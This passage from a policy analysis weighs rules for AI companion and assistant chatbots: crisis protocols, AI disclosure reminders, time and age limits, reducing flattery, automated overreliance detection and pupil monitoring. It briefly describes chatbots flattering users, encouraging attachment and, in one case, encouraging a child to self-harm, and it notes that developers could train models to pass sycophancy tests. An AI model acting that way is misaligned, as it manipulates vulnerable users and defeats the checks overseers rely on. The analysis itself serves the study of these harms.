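California's SB 243 exempts bots "used only for customer service", and China excludes them too. The exemption makes sense for break reminders, since few people talk to a customer service bot for three hours, but less sense for crisis protocols. If a customer like Ruth hints at suicide to a billing bot, SB 243 doesn't require the company to refer her to a crisis line. Lawmakers could keep exempting customer service bots from the relationship rules but require a basic crisis response from any bot that lets the public type freely.

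Similarly, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that employees and students are in a weak position to object. A call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger, but not its employees'.

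The assumption seems to be that customers can go elsewhere. Many can, but someone who owes money to a lender can't discuss the debt with a different lender's bot. Software that detects fear in a customer's voice could help staff to be kind, but a debt collector could use it to exploit that fear.

The ban also covers only software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. An EU school could therefore use a tutor that infers sadness from the words a pupil types, such as "I hate my life", but not one that infers boredom from a pupil's face. The version of AutoTutor that responded to students' expressions and posture would probably be illegal there today. The safety exception is unlikely to apply, since the Commission says it does not cover monitoring general wellbeing.

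Customers will get somewhat more protection from 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply to emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces. The EU postponed the rules to that date, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

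### General assistants between the categories

Suppose a pupil tells her school's AI tutor that she has no friends. Under the English school standards, the tutor should direct her to a person and may need to alert staff. If she types the same sentence into ChatGPT on her own phone, those standards don't apply, even if the same model writes both replies.

It is debatable whether SB 243 would cover ChatGPT. The law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the bot is capable of, and a general assistant with a memory can meet some social needs. Productivity tools are exempt only if they are used for nothing else. But a company could argue that an assistant doesn't sustain a relationship if it forgets most of what people tell it. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* warns that the law may affect chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use. Emma's parents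 are suing Google under SB 243, so their case may test whether a chatbot inside a search engine can count as a companion.

Even a service bot could fall under California's chatbot bill. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel that hopes guests will like its virtual concierge enough to keep talking to it. If the bot remembers a regular guest and chats about her week, it is unclear whether it is still "only" for customer service.

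China's rules leave a similar gap. They exclude work assistants and question-answering services because these don't involve continuing emotional interaction, though users often start to confide in the middle of a task.

Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, so a rule based on a product's stated purpose would miss most of them. A rule based on capability could require break reminders even for people who are formatting a spreadsheet. Tying each duty to what happens in the conversation would be more sensible. The bot would have to give a crisis response whenever someone mentions suicide, and limits on encouraging attachment would apply whenever it engages in personal talk.

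### Reminders that the bot is not human

Most users already know that they are talking to software, though a reminder should help those who believe they are talking to a person. Participants in the four-week British trial knew they were talking to software and still became attached to it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI did not make flattery less persuasive.

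In an opinion paper published in February 2026, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot may even do harm (UW-Milwaukee: *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They fear that reminding an isolated person that their only confidant isn't real could deepen their distress. Another worry is that people may reveal more after such a reminder, although the law doesn't protect what they tell a chatbot as it would protect a conversation with a doctor (WUWM, 2026).

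These arguments are plausible, but the paper does not report a trial. The researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). In Li and Shih's anger experiment, people calmed down less when they believed they were talking to an AI. This is some indirect evidence that frequent reminders might reduce the comfort as well as the attachment.

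A single clear disclosure at the start that the bot is an AI prevents deception and is little burden. There is less reason to repeat it to an adult in the middle of a painful conversation. A child who thinks the bot is a friend who misses her may need the reminder more often, in words she understands.

### Time limits

Time limits are based on the assumption that long sessions harm users. Heavy users tend to report worse outcomes, but no experiment has shown that making them stop earlier improves their wellbeing.

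Session length may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better signs of dependence. One long conversation about a film could trigger a reminder, but a student who checks every decision with a bot in forty short chats a day would not get one. The study doesn't provide a ready-made threshold, because it relied on people's own reports of dependence, which did not match existing questionnaires well.

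Experience with video games gives some reason to doubt that such rules work. In 2019, China restricted how long minors could play online games. David Zendle and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that they had found no credible evidence of an overall fall in heavy gaming. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a change among children. But a determined user can often borrow an adult's account or open a different app, and this is at least as easy with chatbots.

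A limit in a school product only has to stop a tutor from taking up a pupil's whole evening, and a teacher can see when it gets in the way. Even so, the software should not lock while a frightened pupil is typing. A sensible product would stop the lesson at the limit but still let the pupil reach a person who can help.

### Age limits

The best argument for keeping children off companion apps is that companions did far worse than general assistants in crisis tests by Brewster and colleagues. Research on dependence is less informative about children, since nearly all the large studies recruited adults.

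A ban on companion apps could do some good even if teenagers moved to general assistants, but it would do harm if they moved to an obscure companion app with no safeguards. It is unclear which happened after Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s, because the available accounts describe users' distress but not where they went or how they felt months later.

Enforcing any age limit also requires a way to identify children. California's duties under SB 243 start only once the operator knows a user is a minor, whereas New York requires companies to check users' ages. Checking identifies more children, but adults then have to prove their age before they can talk about something private. New York's rule on deleting age data reduces this problem, although a person ashamed of needing the bot may not trust the company to delete it.

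Age limits don't protect vulnerable adults such as Jonathan Gavalas. Turning 18 doesn't change how a bot affects someone, so a company that removes a manipulative feature only for minors should have to explain why it is acceptable for adults.

### Changing the model

The evidence for making a model less relationship-seeking is stronger than the evidence for any reminder. In the four-week British trial, colder versions left people less sad when they parted from the model and did not worsen their emotional or social health. The CoMPASS tests suggest that some companies already train their models to encourage attachment less.

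A company that removed all warmth from its chatbot could take comfort away from people who have little of it, or drive them to a competitor's app. Reducing flattery first would be safer, since a developer could make the chatbot less agreeable while keeping it kind.

The English standards discourage flattery directly, and China's ban on excessively catering to users probably covers it. Neither defines how much flattery is excessive. Regulators could use a test such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, which measures how often a model sides with people whom others have judged to be in the wrong. They would need to change the test cases regularly, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

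### Detecting overreliance automatically

Automatic detection could in principle help the few users who are in trouble and leave most others alone. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested how well it might work on conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded pure role-play, leaving 114 transcripts.

The researchers distinguish emotional reliance, which they don't regard as a problem in itself, from overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. From earlier research they compiled 14 behaviours that might signal overreliance, such as users letting the bot judge whether their feelings are justified, or telling it that they need nobody else. A separate list covers 35 kinds of harm, so that a researcher can record heavy reliance without assuming that it hurt anyone. Three to five people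 labelled each transcript.

At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. Emotional use of ChatGPT is similarly concentrated in a small group. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common behaviour was treating the bot as a genuine companion, which includes asking it about its "life as a spy", followed by sharing details of one's private life. People download companion apps to do these things, and the researchers say neither is harmful in itself.

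The link between overreliance and harm is also partly built into the categories. "Emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours, while "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms and make up about a fifth of the recorded instances, so the behaviour and these harms will tend to appear together. In other cases, a bad reply caused the trouble. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked him his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening, but his distress was not obviously a result of relying on it too much.

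The researchers then asked three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, to find each behaviour. They scored the models with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the model finds). For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached 0.70 and passed a second test of accuracy on messages with and without the behaviour. The two exceptions were returning compulsively to the bot and not needing to talk to others. These are among the most worrying signs, but the first appeared only once and the second five times, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models can detect them.

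Real use would be harder than the test. The test sets contained one message with the behaviour for every four without it, while in the full collection emotional dependence appeared in only 178 of 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector has a precision and a recall of 80% in the test, which gives an F1 of 0.80, slightly better than the best result for emotional dependence. For every 100 real cases it finds 80, and it wrongly flags 20 of the 400 other messages, or 5%. If those rates held across the whole collection, the results would be:

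correct flags: 0.80 × 178 ≈ 142

false flags: 0.05 × 12,548 ≈ 627

share of flags that are correct: 142 ÷ (142 + 627) ≈ 18%

More than four in five flags would be wrong. The true share could be lower, because half of the test's other messages contained a different overreliance behaviour, which made them unusually easy to confuse with the one being flagged. It could also be higher, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of model and instructions for each behaviour using the same conversations on which they report its results. They warn that precision in ordinary use still needs testing.

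The study also can't show that early detection would prevent harm. Half of the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps had chat histories covering no more than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show dependence developing. Only adults who wrote in English and were willing to donate their chats took part.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on patterns that recur or build up, and matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If a user keeps asking a bot to decide whether her boyfriend was wrong, the bot could ask what she thinks before it answers. This does little harm if the detector is wrong, but cutting off her access or contacting a relative could do a lot. The researchers argue that automatic detection alone should never justify either of those steps.

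### Monitoring what pupils feel

The privacy problem with monitoring is most serious in schools, because pupils often can't refuse the software. Under the English standards, products should not only send emergency alerts but also monitor how much personal and emotional information each pupil shares and report concerning patterns to staff. The reports should describe the kind of information shared without directly disclosing what the pupil wrote. But if a teacher reads that a boy has mentioned his family eleven times this month, she still learns something he may not have wanted her to know.

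Pupils who expect this may say less, or confide in an app that the school can't see. There are good replies to part of this objection. Schools have a duty to protect children, and somebody needs to find out if a pupil types that she plans to die tonight. Under the data protection regulator's code for children's services, children should know when someone is monitoring them, and the English standards limit what suppliers store and who can see it. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own computers, so they didn't have to send intimate chats to an outside AI company, and a school supplier could do the same.

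These replies justify alerts about danger much better than they justify routine reports on every pupil's feelings. An alert has a clear purpose and may save a life. A monthly summary relies on weaker signals, and there is no evidence yet that it helps pupils.

False alarms also take up staff time and may lead to awkward conversations with pupils who were fine. A boy who revises at midnight before an exam could set off the check for night-time use, and a crude filter might flag an essay on the Great Depression. The standards partly deal with this through graded responses, since the software can offer a support page after a weak sign and alert staff only after a strong one.

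How long software waits before alerting someone should depend on the risk. For emotional dependence, it could wait until the same signs had appeared in several different weeks. This would remove many chance errors, and a delay of a few weeks matters little for a habit that takes months to form. For a suicide threat, it should alert someone at the first clear message, and the school has to accept more false alarms as a result.

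### When protection means cutting someone off

Ending a dependent user's access can itself cause harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who woke up to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes people who felt "pushed away" after a platform changed, and one who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. These posts can't show how common such reactions are, but they fit the rise in distressed language that Do and colleagues found after companies withdrew or altered companions.

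Enforcement could cause the same kind of loss. Under SB 243, an operator without a suicide protocol must not let its bot talk to users. China can order a service to close, and its ban on virtual partners for minors presumably ended some teenagers' existing relationships. Regulators need these powers, because a company could ignore the rules if it knew that regulators would not act for fear of distressing its users.

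Rules should govern how companion services close. China requires providers to give advance notice before closing a service, or prompt notice if that is impossible, while SB 243 has no such rule. A regulator could also require companies to announce a closing date, let users save their conversations, and reduce the service's hours gradually. Nobody has tested whether a gradual reduction helps people who have relied on a companion for years, though a short experiment suggests that a warning makes the loss easier.

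A gradual ending is sometimes too slow. If a bot is encouraging a 13-year-old to hurt herself, the company should stop it at once, even though she may be desperate to get it back. She will then need a person to contact her that day, because she may have been confiding only in the bot.
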